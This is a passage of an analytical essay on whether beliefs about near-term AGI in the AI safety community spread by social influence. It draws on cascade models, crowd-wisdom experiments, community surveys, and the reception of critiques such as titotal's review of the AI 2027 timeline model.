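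In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. The model works the same way if they instead announce in turn whether AGI is near or far. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the outset, and each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each person hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them.

1. The first person's evidence points to "near", so she says "near". Everyone can infer what her evidence was.
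2. The second person also says "near" if his evidence agrees with hers. If it points to "far", the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that, one way or the other, he says "near".
3. The third person's evidence points to "far". It cancels out the first person's evidence, which leaves only what the second person said. If AGI is near, he had an 85% chance of saying "near" (70% from his evidence and 15% from the coin). If AGI is far, he had a 65% chance (30% and 35%). The odds are 85 to 65, so the third person should think there is a 57% chance that AGI is near. She says "near", against her own evidence.
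4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "near" whatever her evidence was. Her announcement therefore tells him nothing, and he is in the same position as she was. So is everyone after him.

This is an information cascade. Nobody after the second person adds anything to what the group knows, even if thousands speak and most have evidence that points to "far".

Cascades start quickly. If p is the chance that a person's evidence is right, the chance that no cascade has started after n people (where n is even) is:

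(p − p²)^(n/2)

With p at 70%, that is about 0.04% after ten people. Even if the evidence is barely better than a coin toss, it is under 0.1%. The chance that the group ends up in the wrong cascade is:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

When p is 70%, this is about 25%. A thousand people who all say the same thing would be right 75% of the time, hardly more often than one person relying on her own evidence. If each had voted on their own evidence without hearing the others, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

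A mistaken cascade can last because people see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see both. In that version, a run of mistaken decisions eventually ends, because contrary evidence accumulates until it outweighs the early announcements. They deliberately studied the case in which people learn least from each other. Forecasters who publish exact probabilities and explain their reasons give others much more information, so a complete cascade is less likely among them. Someone who hears only that a respected colleague "has short timelines" is much closer to the people in the model.

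Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows that it rests on very little information, so a small amount of new public information can reverse it. The cascade model therefore fits an opinion that swings suddenly on minor news better than one that survives strong evidence against it. The second kind would need another explanation, such as good evidence in its favour or the distrust of outsiders that defines an echo chamber.

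### How many opinions are there?

People can make the same mistake without influencing each other. A hundred forecasters might work alone but all extend the same published graph of AI progress. If the graph measures the wrong thing, all their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, note that the usual explanation for the wisdom of crowds rests on two assumptions. People must be right on average, and their errors must not be positively correlated. Some simple algebra shows how much depends on the second. Suppose that each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ² (a measure of how large the errors usually are), and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is:

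(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the forecasts were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ² divided by the number of forecasts. The number of independent forecasts that would be as accurate as the correlated ones is therefore:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people count for about 3.3 independent ones, and ten already count for 2.7. Adding more people soon makes almost no difference because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. But a critic whose mistakes are negatively correlated with the group's can improve its average more than another independent forecaster would.

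The same reasoning shows how much information the hub's group has lost. If the eleven members' starting errors were independent and equally large, a plain average would have used eleven opinions. The average they reached by listening to each other gives 5/6 of the weight to the hub and 1/60 to each follower. The effective number of opinions in that average is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, or about 1.4.

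Shared errors also matter in surveys of researchers. ESPAI had 2,778 respondents in 2023, but if the correlation between any two respondents' errors were only 0.05, their average would be about as accurate as that of 20 independent forecasters. The narrow confidence band around the ESPAI average doesn't account for shared errors.

Nobody knows ρ, the true correlation between forecasters' errors, for AGI dates. We can't infer it from their agreement, because two forecasters may agree because they are both right. Estimating it would require many questions with known answers, to check whether the same people were wrong together. AGI will arrive only once, so the best available substitute is people's record on smaller questions about AI, where their errors may be more or less correlated than their errors about AGI.

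### Experiments on social influence

The models show what could happen under certain assumptions. To find out what people do when they see each other's estimates, researchers have mostly used factual questions, because they know the answers and can measure the errors.

The tradition goes back to Francis Galton, who studied guesses of an ox's weight at a farmers' fair. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports that there were 784 independent guesses. Galton found that the median guess of such a crowd could be more accurate than experts' estimates.

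In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested whether this accuracy survives when people know what others think. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. For two questions, they learned nothing about each other's answers. For another two, they saw their group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw everyone's individual estimates. They sat in separate cubicles and could not talk, and the team paid them for accuracy, so they had no reason to conform.

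When students could see other people's answers, they became more confident and their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, or outside it, so an adviser who assumed the truth lay somewhere in the middle would have done worse than before.

An identity that the team uses shows exactly what they gained and lost. If errors are squared, then for any group:

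collective error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose AGI arrives in 2045, and three people had predicted 2030, 2040 and 2050. Their average is 2040, so the collective error is 5² = 25. The average individual error is 91.7 and the diversity is 66.7. If they had compared notes and changed their answers to 2039, 2040 and 2041, the collective error would still be 25, but the average individual error would drop to 25.7 because the two outer forecasts moved towards the middle. Each change was sensible on average for the person who made it. But the range no longer includes 2045, and an outsider who sees three forecasts within two years of each other will probably trust them more than she should.

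A few students guessed far too high, which distorted the ordinary average. The true population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the average first guess was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured collective accuracy with the geometric mean (132), which is much less sensitive to very high guesses. However, the students who saw an average saw the ordinary one. It was usually much too high, and it pulled their low guesses up towards the truth. That may be why the collective error fell slightly in those groups, and the team warns that other questions could give a different result.

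Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned people to a control group, a decentralised network in which everyone had an equal voice, or a centralised network in which some members had much more influence than others. Each network had 40 people. Everyone first answered alone, and those in the networks could then revise their answers after seeing their contacts' estimates. In the decentralised networks, the group's estimates became more accurate even as people's answers grew more alike. In the centralised networks, accuracy suffered, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

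The group's average can improve because people who know more about a question tend to change their answers less. If everyone had equal influence and gave the same weight to other people's answers, the average would stay where it was. Suppose AGI arrives in 2045. One person has predicted 2045 and gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9, while another has predicted 2030 and gives her opinion a weight of 0.5. By the same arithmetic as for the hub and her followers, they settle on 2042.5, five years closer to the truth than their original average of 2037.5. Their average improves because the person who hardly moves is right, whereas the hub in the earlier example might have been badly wrong.

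So it matters whether people who are confident about AGI are confident because they know more. In a quiz, someone who has read about the subject can tell fairly well whether her answer is good, but nobody has had practice at predicting when AGI will arrive and then finding out the result. If confidence about AGI comes from temperament or from having a large audience, the process that improved the decentralised groups might not help, and could make the average worse.

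### Why the experiments disagree

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, describes centralisation as the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. That fits his experiment with Becker and Brackbill, but it doesn't easily explain the Zurich result. Every student in a Zurich group saw the same information, so none was more central than the others, yet their collective estimates did not significantly improve.

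Almaatouq and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such findings. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups and found that the effect of a centralised network depends on people's initial estimates. Decentralised influence produced smaller errors when those estimates were fairly symmetrical, but centralised influence did better when a few people had given extremely high answers. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, showing that whether social influence helps depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd was at the start.

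Giving one person extra influence can make a group's forecast more accurate. Suppose five people predict that AGI will arrive in 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2400, and it arrives in 2045. Their average is 2114, and four of the five are closer to the truth than that. If one of the five, chosen at random, had a large influence on the others, she would probably pull the group away from the extreme forecast. AGI forecasts are often skewed this way, because nobody can predict a date before today but some people give dates centuries away.

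This argument for hubs is weaker than it looks. In Almaatouq and colleagues' model, everyone is equally likely to be the central person, but in real life people may become central because they have been right before or because they say startling things. Anyone worried about extreme forecasts can also use the median, which is 2045 in this example, without giving anybody special influence.

### What agreement is worth

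All these processes can make people agree when they are wrong, but people also agree when they have looked at the same good evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of about thirty years of research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, finds that, in theory, learning from others can combine scattered information efficiently but can also stop a group from learning at all.

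An outsider therefore needs to estimate how likely the group would have been to agree if the claim were false. Suppose she gives near-term AGI a 30% chance, then learns that a community expects it. She thinks the community had a 90% chance of reaching that view if AGI is near. If she thinks it had only a 10% chance of reaching it otherwise, she should raise her estimate to about 79%. If she thinks it had an 80% chance of reaching it anyway, because its members all listen to the same few people, she should raise her estimate only to about 33%. Learning that the members share the same few sources removes most of her reason to update, but it gives her no reason to go below 30%.

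Opinions can be good even when few of them are independent. Astronomers agree almost to the second about when the next solar eclipse will begin. They use the same measurements and equations, so they are likely to share any errors, and a thousand astronomers may provide little more evidence than one. Their prediction is still extremely reliable because they have tested the method on many earlier eclipses.

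To separate shared evidence from social influence, a researcher would ideally collect people's estimates and reasons before they had heard anyone else's. This is easy in an experiment that keeps students apart, but it is mostly too late to do it for AGI. A confidential survey doesn't solve the problem, because respondents may have spent years reading each other's forecasts.

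## Is there evidence that views on near-term AGI spread this way?

Most of the evidence on whether people in AI safety got their views on near-term AGI from each other is weak, and it doesn't all support the same conclusion. The evidence consists of first-hand accounts, a few polls, a small study that brought together people with opposing views, and well-known forecasters' published revisions to their forecasts.

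### Newcomers who had heard only one view

The most direct evidence of a bubble comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doubts that foundation models (large systems trained on very broad data, such as the language models behind ChatGPT) will scale to AGI. In a comment on Bouchard's April 2025 post, signed Yarrow, Byrnes described conversations with a couple of dozen AI safety researchers at an effective altruism conference earlier that year. Several of them, all quite new to the field, seemed never to have considered that foundation models might not be enough to reach AGI, or to have realised that AI research includes anything else.

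In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents shared Byrnes's doubts about scaling. If a newcomer had discussed the question with five randomly chosen respondents, the chance of meeting no doubters would have been 0.24⁵, or less than one in a thousand. So either these newcomers had been talking to a very unusual sample of AI researchers, or the doubters they met had kept quiet.

Byrnes doesn't give an exact number of newcomers. Beginners in any subject also know few objections to what they have just learned. A fair comparison would need new machine-learning students at a university, some of whom may never have considered that foundation models could scale to AGI.

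The rest of Byrnes's account is evidence against a bubble. Apart from the newcomers and a few people who agreed with him, everyone understood his position, and most had substantive counterarguments. Nearly everyone was so interested in his reasons that he grew tired of repeating them. Bouchard replied that the newcomers' ignorance supported her charge of insularity. Another commenter objected that nothing in Byrnes's report showed a community closed to criticism, and much of it showed the opposite. Under Nguyen's definitions, both could be right. The report is fairly good evidence that some newcomers were in a bubble in early 2025, and that more experienced people at the same conference were not, at least on this question.

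Most of the people Byrnes spoke to also wanted to defend a weaker claim than pure scaling, which was that foundation models would reach AGI with modifications nobody has invented yet. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the AI safety field, many expected the first human-level AI to be the same kind of system as GPT-4, probably larger and with some new tweaks, while a smaller handful thought it would need bigger breakthroughs. These views look like the reverse of the AAAI sample's, but some of the difference may come from the wording, because someone who expects a larger GPT-4 plus several inventions could truthfully tell the AAAI that scaling alone is unlikely to work. Asking both groups the same question would show how much of the difference comes from wording.

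A group could also sound more united than it is if its members mostly discuss the outcome they think most likely. Byrnes noticed that people who gave a probability nearly always left 10% or 20% for AGI coming from a completely different kind of AI, but mostly thought and talked as if it would come from foundation models. He admits that he does the same with his own favoured view. If a hundred people each give one route an 80% chance and then discuss only that route, a visitor will hear no doubt. This can happen without anyone copying anyone else, and a survey that asks for probabilities would reveal the doubt.

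### What people filter out

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that selection affects both which people join the community and which arguments reach it. Self-selection among people is familiar, but the selection of arguments is less obvious.

Suppose there are 20 good arguments for near-term AGI and 20 against it, and anyone who spends a year looking for arguments on one side finds one of that side's 20 at random. If 30 people look for arguments in favour and three look for arguments against, the first group will find about 16 different arguments and the second about three. A newcomer who reads everything they found and weighs it fairly will see about 16 good arguments for near-term AGI and three against, even though the question is evenly balanced and nobody has hidden anything from her.

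Sempere's argument is a good reason to expect some bias, but it doesn't yet show how large the bias is. Nobody can count the arguments that people never looked for, but the filter on people would be easier to measure. An organisation that runs introductory courses on AI safety could ask participants for their timelines at the start, then compare the answers of those who stay with the answers of those who drop out.

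The field's institutions may strengthen both filters. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how, in the early 2010s, people who hoped to build highly intelligent AI for everyone's benefit went to organisations such as DeepMind, which offered more resources and research time than universities could. The article calls AI safety a radical experiment in organising science, and argues that its researchers may be solving academia's problems by creating their own. People who work outside universities run into the kind of researcher who answers the AAAI's surveys less often.

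But separation only makes a bubble possible, and it isolates both sides. Transformer also points out that companies now develop most of the important components of the leading language models. A university researcher who rarely meets anyone from those companies may be missing relevant information too.

In one case, an insider's opinion about what experts think can be traced to the public. A draft careers guide by the charity 80,000 Hours said that many experts "now" think current machine-learning methods could create transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An invited commenter objected that "now" implied the number of such experts was growing, and that the guide gave no evidence for this. A senior person at Anthropic replied that the number was growing meaningfully and that they did not want to lose the point to "measurability bias",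 and the sentence stayed in the guide.

The guide's author later explained that the claim also rested on surveys and on conversations with many other people in the field, and admitted worrying that the community had a selection bias towards short timelines. The critic had thought all along that the person from Anthropic was probably right. At the time, though, surveys showed no change in researchers' predicted dates, which became much earlier only in 2023. The insider may have noticed a real change before it appeared in surveys, or may have been describing the views of acquaintances. This is only one sentence in one guide, but it shows how people choosing a career can be given an insider's impression as a statement about what experts think.

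### How much the community disagrees

Answers to LessWrong's 2023 survey varied widely, which suggests that members of the community had not averaged their dates until they agreed. Of the 558 respondents, 397 gave a year for the singularity, which usually means the point at which AI starts to improve itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The median was 2040. A quarter of the answers were 2033 or earlier, and another quarter were 2060 or later.

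The ESPAI respondents who named years in 2023 also gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040. The two groups were forecasting different events, but on this question the members of LessWrong were not far from published researchers.

The same survey asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median answer was 2030, and the middle half of answers ran from 2026 to 2035, a range of nine years compared with 27 for the first question. A writer could cite the first question to show that the community is divided, or the second to show that it agrees on near-term AGI. The second sounds closer to the usual meaning of AGI, but it doesn't specify whether AI must do all such tasks or only some. About 30 people answered that AI could already do this, and the survey's organiser thought the wording gave some support to that answer.

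An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum supports the picture of a community with short timelines, though only 34 people answered. Their median dates for AGI were distributed as follows:

| Median date for AGI | People | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | about 5 | about 15% |
| 2032 or earlier | 16 | 47% |
| 2035 or earlier | 23 | 68% |
| After 2050 | 4 | 12% |

The 34 respondents chose whether to answer, so they weren't a random sample of Forum users. Even if they had been, the share of users whose date was 2032 or earlier could be anywhere from about 31% to 63%. The poll is therefore weak evidence about the Forum as a whole. Of the respondents, a clear majority expected near-term AGI, but few expected it by 2030.

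Bouchard, commenting as Yarrow, argued that seemingly vigorous disagreement in the community is often over small differences, such as whether AGI is three years away or seven. The singularity answers don't fit that description, since a quarter of them gave dates 37 or more years away. The Forum poll fits it better, because 30 of the 34 respondents expected AGI within about 25 years.

A spread of opinion doesn't rule out social influence, either. The majority illusion occurs when a group is divided but its best-known members agree. If the 15% who expect AGI earliest write most of the popular posts, a reader could easily conclude that nearly everyone on the Forum expects AGI by 2030. Researchers could test this by comparing people's poll answers with how much they post and how many people read their posts.

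The LessWrong survey asked for the worst thing about the site, and its organiser remembered often seeing the answer "echo chamber".

### Two months of argument

A person in a bubble should change her mind when she hears what she has been missing. FRI came close to testing this in April and May 2023. After finding large disagreements about AI risk in its 2022 tournament, it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. In what FRI called an adversarial collaboration, the two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed, and saw a great deal of new information and many opposing arguments.

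The two groups' views changed very little. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the study's full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%, about 170 times smaller.

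These numbers limit how much the sceptics can have averaged their opinions with those of the other side. Suppose a sceptic had given a weight of w to a concerned participant's 20% and the rest to her own earlier figure, as people do in DeGroot's model. Her earlier figure can't have been below zero, so her new one must be at least 20% × w. If she ended at 0.12%, then:

w ≤ 0.12 / 20 = 0.006

She gave the other side's number at most 0.6% of the weight. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude rather than percentages could have given it somewhat more, but these people clearly did not move towards the views of the people they were talking to.

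The result is fairly good evidence that missing information didn't cause the disagreement between these 22 people. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because FRI chose participants who disagreed strongly. Someone who had picked up an opinion from friends might give it up after a few good conversations, but would be less likely to qualify for such a study. The result also can't rule out an echo chamber, because people who had learned to distrust the other side would keep their views, as would people who had considered its arguments carefully and found them weak.

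The participants were forecasting catastrophe, not the arrival of AGI. But 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, so they may have disagreed with the concerned group partly about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause one.

A study of newcomers like the ones Byrnes met would be a better test. Researchers would ask them when they expect AGI, introduce them to well-informed sceptics and supporters of short timelines, and ask again some weeks later. If newcomers changed their forecasts much more than experienced people did, that would suggest newcomers' opinions depend heavily on whom they happen to meet first.

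### When forecasters change their minds together

Changes in forecasters' timelines can also be evidence of influence. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the published timelines of 15 people and organisations, including Kokotajlo, Amodei, Hassabis, Todd, Erdil, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. It defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

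From 2023 to early 2025, most of the 15 moved their dates earlier, though Besiroglu did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

It would be easy to take this as proof that they copy each other. But people who watch the same technology should also change their minds at about the same time, just as farmers who have never met all expect a worse harvest after a drought. The two explanations predict different things:

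| What to check | If forecasters respond to the same evidence | If they respond to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They revise soon after a new model or result appears, in no particular order | They revise after a prominent forecaster does |
| Size of the change | Everyone shifts, and the gaps between them mostly remain | People move towards the prominent forecaster's date, and the gaps shrink |
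| Outsiders | People with no contact with the group move the same way | Outsiders stay put or move later |
| Private forecasts made before any discussion | They have already changed | They change only after the discussion |

The tracker can't show who changed their forecast first, because FutureSearch rounds the forecasts to four points in time to make the pattern easier to see. A revision from January 2026 may therefore appear under "late 2025". The tracker's author also chose whom to include, and acknowledges that it is a stretch to say that some of them use the same definition. Several of the 15 forecasters are also closely connected. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast as a team, and Besiroglu and Erdil founded a company together.

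Even so, the reversals mean that something other than averaging must have moved at least some of the forecasters, though the rest may have followed them. In DeGroot's model, people who only average each other's opinions stay within the range they started in and approach agreement steadily. Their forecasts wouldn't move earlier, then later, then earlier again unless they changed whom they trusted or learned something from outside the group.

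FutureSearch links the three phases to three periods in the industry. It says people moved their forecasts earlier after ChatGPT, later when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini models were most influential, and earlier again after Anthropic made rapid progress. This fits the shared-evidence explanation, but it is easy to find an event to match any revision after the fact.

The author adds that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next. If she gives AGI by 2032 a 50% chance today, but is confident that next month's news will raise it to 60%, she already has most of her reason to say 60%. The author then admits to having a fairly good idea which way the next revision will go. A predictable revision could mean that a forecaster is gradually moving towards other people's dates, or that she is slow to accept evidence she has already seen.

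The best evidence on outsiders comes from ESPAI, whose HLMI date moved earlier in both the 2023 and 2024 rounds. Thousands of published researchers moved in the same direction as most of the tracked forecasters, and probably few of them were following Kokotajlo or Lifland. This is moderately strong evidence that the forecasters were responding to real changes in AI. It isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT also brought talk about AGI to people who had never paid attention to it.

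No equally good check exists for the reversal of 2025. AI Impacts has published no survey of researchers from that year, and Metaculus is one of the 15 forecasters in the tracker, so it isn't an independent check. Over the nine months to spring 2026, LEAP's experts slightly raised their rating of how important AI will be in 2040. They don't seem to have become pessimistic, but that question isn't about dates. The nine months also include the start of 2026, when the tracked forecasters were moving earlier again.

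Erdil and Kokotajlo have both changed their forecasts, but their medians are still 13 years apart. If they were averaging each other's dates, the gap should have narrowed by much more. They are only one pair, though, and a smaller gap would have been ambiguous, since very clear evidence also makes people's forecasts converge.

Even exact dates might not settle the question of timing, because a publication can be both evidence and a social signal, as METR's report on Anthropic may have been.

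Private forecasts would be the most helpful evidence. On the day a major model comes out, a researcher could ask a few hundred people for their timelines before they read any commentary, then ask them again two weeks later. Changes in their timelines before the first answer would come from the model or rumours about it, while changes between the two answers would come from discussion and from using the model themselves. A second group that agreed to avoid the commentary would help separate the effect of discussion from that of using the model.

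### Do sceptics have the same problem?

Sceptics also have social circles and preferred sources, and there are arguments they haven't heard. Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts found that their opinions formed clusters, and that many were unfamiliar with concepts the other side relies on. Those who worried least about AI were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. They may be unworried because they haven't heard the arguments, or they may not have looked for them because the subject didn't worry them. Like FRI's study, the survey concerns risk rather than when AGI will arrive, so it is only indirect evidence about timelines.

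Stable forecasts need explaining as much as changing ones do. Researchers' HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved a great deal. The respondents may have judged correctly that these improvements didn't bring AGI closer. Or they may have stayed near a date that seemed respectable because their colleagues gave it, and changed their forecasts only after the very public release of ChatGPT. We can't tell from the survey averages which explanation is right.

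Sceptical claims can circulate after they are out of date. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported on 12 October that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034, and added that he was not alone in reassessing. Kokotajlo had made that revision in January. By April, FutureSearch had found that he had since moved his date earlier again, as had everyone else it tracked who changed their date in those months. In November, he said that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all.

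Much of the article's other evidence was also old. It cites a 2024 remark by François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, which people were sharing again that October. It also cites the AAAI survey from March 2025 and a December 2025 prediction that progress would stall by 2027, though it does include test results from September 2026. The site's summary for search engines uses the phrase "Experts agree", but the article relies on a handful of well-known sceptics and one survey about method. Schmidt made much the same mistake when he treated the opinions of people he knew as a consensus.

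Voss's article is a single piece on a small news site, so it can't show that sceptics in general are in a bubble. It does suggest that Bouchard's point about people repeating shockingly early dates is too narrow, because a late date is just as interesting when it comes from someone famous for an early one. Researchers could test for a bubble among sceptics by asking them when Kokotajlo now expects AGI and counting how many answer 2034.

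## How is criticism of short timelines received?

Members of an echo chamber have heard the critics and distrust them, while people in a bubble haven't heard them. How a community treats its critics can therefore help distinguish an echo chamber from a bubble.

A group receives criticism well when its members answer the critic's actual argument, correct any errors the critic finds, and let the critic keep taking part without losing standing. Members don't have to agree, because some criticism is wrong. Politeness isn't enough, since a group can thank its critics and change nothing. A group that listens only to critics from its own ranks could also still be an echo chamber.

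### Bouchard's list of reasons

In an April 2025 post, Bouchard complained that people who expect AGI soon are closed even to gentle criticism, so the replies to it were a small test of her claim.

Much of the argument was about one sentence, in which Bouchard said that AI progress didn't look like an exponential trend faster than Moore's law (roughly one doubling every two years). A commenter pointed to METR's measurements, which implied about four doublings in two years, and asked which benchmarks showed slower growth. Bouchard chose ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people find easy, and listed seven models that had scored 0.0%. Someone pointed out in reply that two newer models had scored 0.8% and 4%. That is a fivefold rise, or more than two doublings, in about a year.

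Bouchard admitted that she hadn't thought the comparison through. She said that anything can double quickly from a low enough base. She proposed a new wording, and on 12 April she added footnotes to the post. One critic told her that nearly everyone already agreed that AGI by 2030 would need growth faster than Moore's law. He encouraged her to argue that such growth was unlikely, because people disagreed about that.

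Another commenter called her list of zeros "somewhat disingenuous", because the current leaderboard listed one of the seven models at 1.5% and another at 0.8%. She found the word unnecessarily hostile and said she had taken the figures from a blog post of 24 March. Someone replied that the post contained only two of her seven zeros and didn't mention the other five models. The commenters were right about the numbers, but her carelessness doesn't show that she was dishonest.

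A fellow sceptic among the readers also offered a bet of up to $10,000 to the commenter who had cited METR.

Readers answered Bouchard's arguments in detail, and Byrnes reported in the same thread that people at a conference had been eager to hear his doubts. Nearly all the corrections addressed Bouchard's mistakes. However, one commenter warned against relying too much on METR's graph, because it didn't show that GPT-3 had been a bigger advance than GPT-4.

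A cognitive science researcher who had criticised the movement's views on AI since 2018 got a warmer answer around the same time. He had attacked an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for relying on benchmarks to predict when AI would surpass human researchers. One of the two replied that he had mostly represented them accurately, that benchmark results don't necessarily carry over to real work, and that short timelines looked less likely than they had six months or a year before. He added that the essay hadn't argued for AGI by 2030, and that he also thought AGI by then was unlikely if it meant AI that no human could outperform at basically any cognitive skill. Bouchard had reached similar conclusions but met with more hostility, so disagreement alone can't explain the difference. It may have come from tone, from Bouchard's errors, or from who happened to reply.

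### How FRI came to correct its report

The Forecasting Research Institute reported its panelists' predictions of a future vote as if they were probabilities. Bouchard recorded the dispute over this in dated edits to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 November | Bouchard notes that FRI asked for shares of the panel but reported probabilities |
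| Between 15 and 20 November | Connacher Murphy of FRI promises to add the words "best matching", but defends reporting the results as probabilities |
| 20 November | Bouchard adds a separate objection, that nobody can work out the panelists' probabilities from the vote shares they predict |
| 2 December | She reports that FRI has reworded both the report and its announcement on the Forum |
| 6 December | She links to titotal's full explanation of the error |

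FRI corrected its report within 18 days. Murphy thanked Bouchard for setting out her criticisms clearly and asked her to suggest experiments on framing. He also said that some people at FRI found the scenario questions much less compelling than the rest of the survey. Another reader agreed with Bouchard about the scenarios and still struggled to see how anyone could accept the framing.

But FRI accepted Bouchard's argument about the main error only after she passed it to titotal. Murphy had told her that he wasn't following her points, and after a few attempts she turned to titotal because she thought his reputation and knowledge of mathematics would make him more convincing. titotal credited her with finding the mistake, and Murphy and his colleague Ezra Karger checked titotal's article for factual errors before he published it.

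If FRI accepted the argument only because a better-known person made it, that would be a sign of the distrust Nguyen describes. But titotal also made a better argument. Bouchard thought the right answer in her volcano example was 100% of volcanologists, but the best answer under FRI's scoring rule is 51%. Her example was one of the few in which the predicted share and the probability are the same, so Murphy had some reason to be unconvinced. titotal's examples, in which the panel could be wrong, made the difference between the two clear. The exchange can't show how much his reputation helped.

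The case is also only indirect evidence of how people with short timelines respond to criticism, because FRI's staff had a report to defend but no obvious stake in AGI arriving soon.

### The critique of AI 2027

The reception of *AI 2027* is a more direct test, because its authors are among the best-known people with short timelines. Besides the scenario, they published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would exist, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

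*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published on 19 June 2025, criticized the assumptions and code of AI 2027's timeline model. The post reached 286 points on the Effective Altruism Forum. Eli Lifland, an AI 2027 author, had looked it over for errors in advance, and titotal described the AI 2027 team as helpful and kind in their correspondence.

Lifland first replied in a comment, on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded several mistakes, including the team's sharing of a graph on Twitter that didn't represent the model's typical results. He also said the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but later edited the comment to say it plausibly would.

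The team's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, reports the effect of fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few the team found itself. With Lifland's settings, the fixes moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The mistakes that titotal had identified directly accounted for nine of the 27 months. The team had advertised a bounty for criticism beforehand, and it paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

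The team still rejects most of titotal's criticisms. The largest disagreement is over how METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, will grow. If it doubles at regular intervals, its growth is exponential. The original model gave a 45% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes D months, and each later doubling takes a fraction r less time than the previous one. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take:

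D + D(1 − r) + D(1 − r)² + … = D / r

If AI takes five months to double the length of the tasks it can complete, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it can complete tasks of any length after 50 months. Someone who accepts a superexponential curve like this has nearly accepted a short timeline. titotal objected that the curve had almost no evidence behind it and that many other curves fit the same data. The forecasters liked his section on those other curves, but they now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would be better than them at tasks of every length and so have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. That is a reason to expect growth to speed up at some point if such an AI is ever built, but it doesn't establish when.

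Readers also questioned the forecasters' honesty. One suspected them of adjusting the technical details to fit their intuitions, and called the forecast "good propaganda if nothing else". Lifland answered that he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent, and that the number of adjustable settings was a reason to distrust the forecast. He considered adding a prominent warning that the model depended on intuitive guesses, but hesitated because he thought "non-rationalists", people outside the community around LessWrong, might then dismiss the model as useless. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. His hesitation is a small sign of the attitude Nguyen looks for, because he was inclined to trust his own community with the warning but worried about how outsiders would use it.

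Several people objected to the tone of titotal's title, but they did not use it as a reason to ignore the critique. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was very thankful for the substance but wished titotal had left "bad" out of the title. In the LessWrong comments on that post, someone who had helped with *AI 2027* said the scenario had done nothing nearly as crude. Another reader would have preferred a title that called the graphs made up and unjustified, since people would at least learn from it what was wrong with them. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger called the critique phenomenal and recommended it, while defending the use of imperfect models.

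Whether or not the model was bad, the modelers checked titotal's criticism, paid for it and published a later date because of it. But titotal was already a respected member of the Forum, and he criticized the model on its own terms. The case shows that this community can correct an error that a trusted critic finds in the code. An unknown critic who thought the whole exercise worthless might have been treated differently.

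### A call for alarm that its author withdrew

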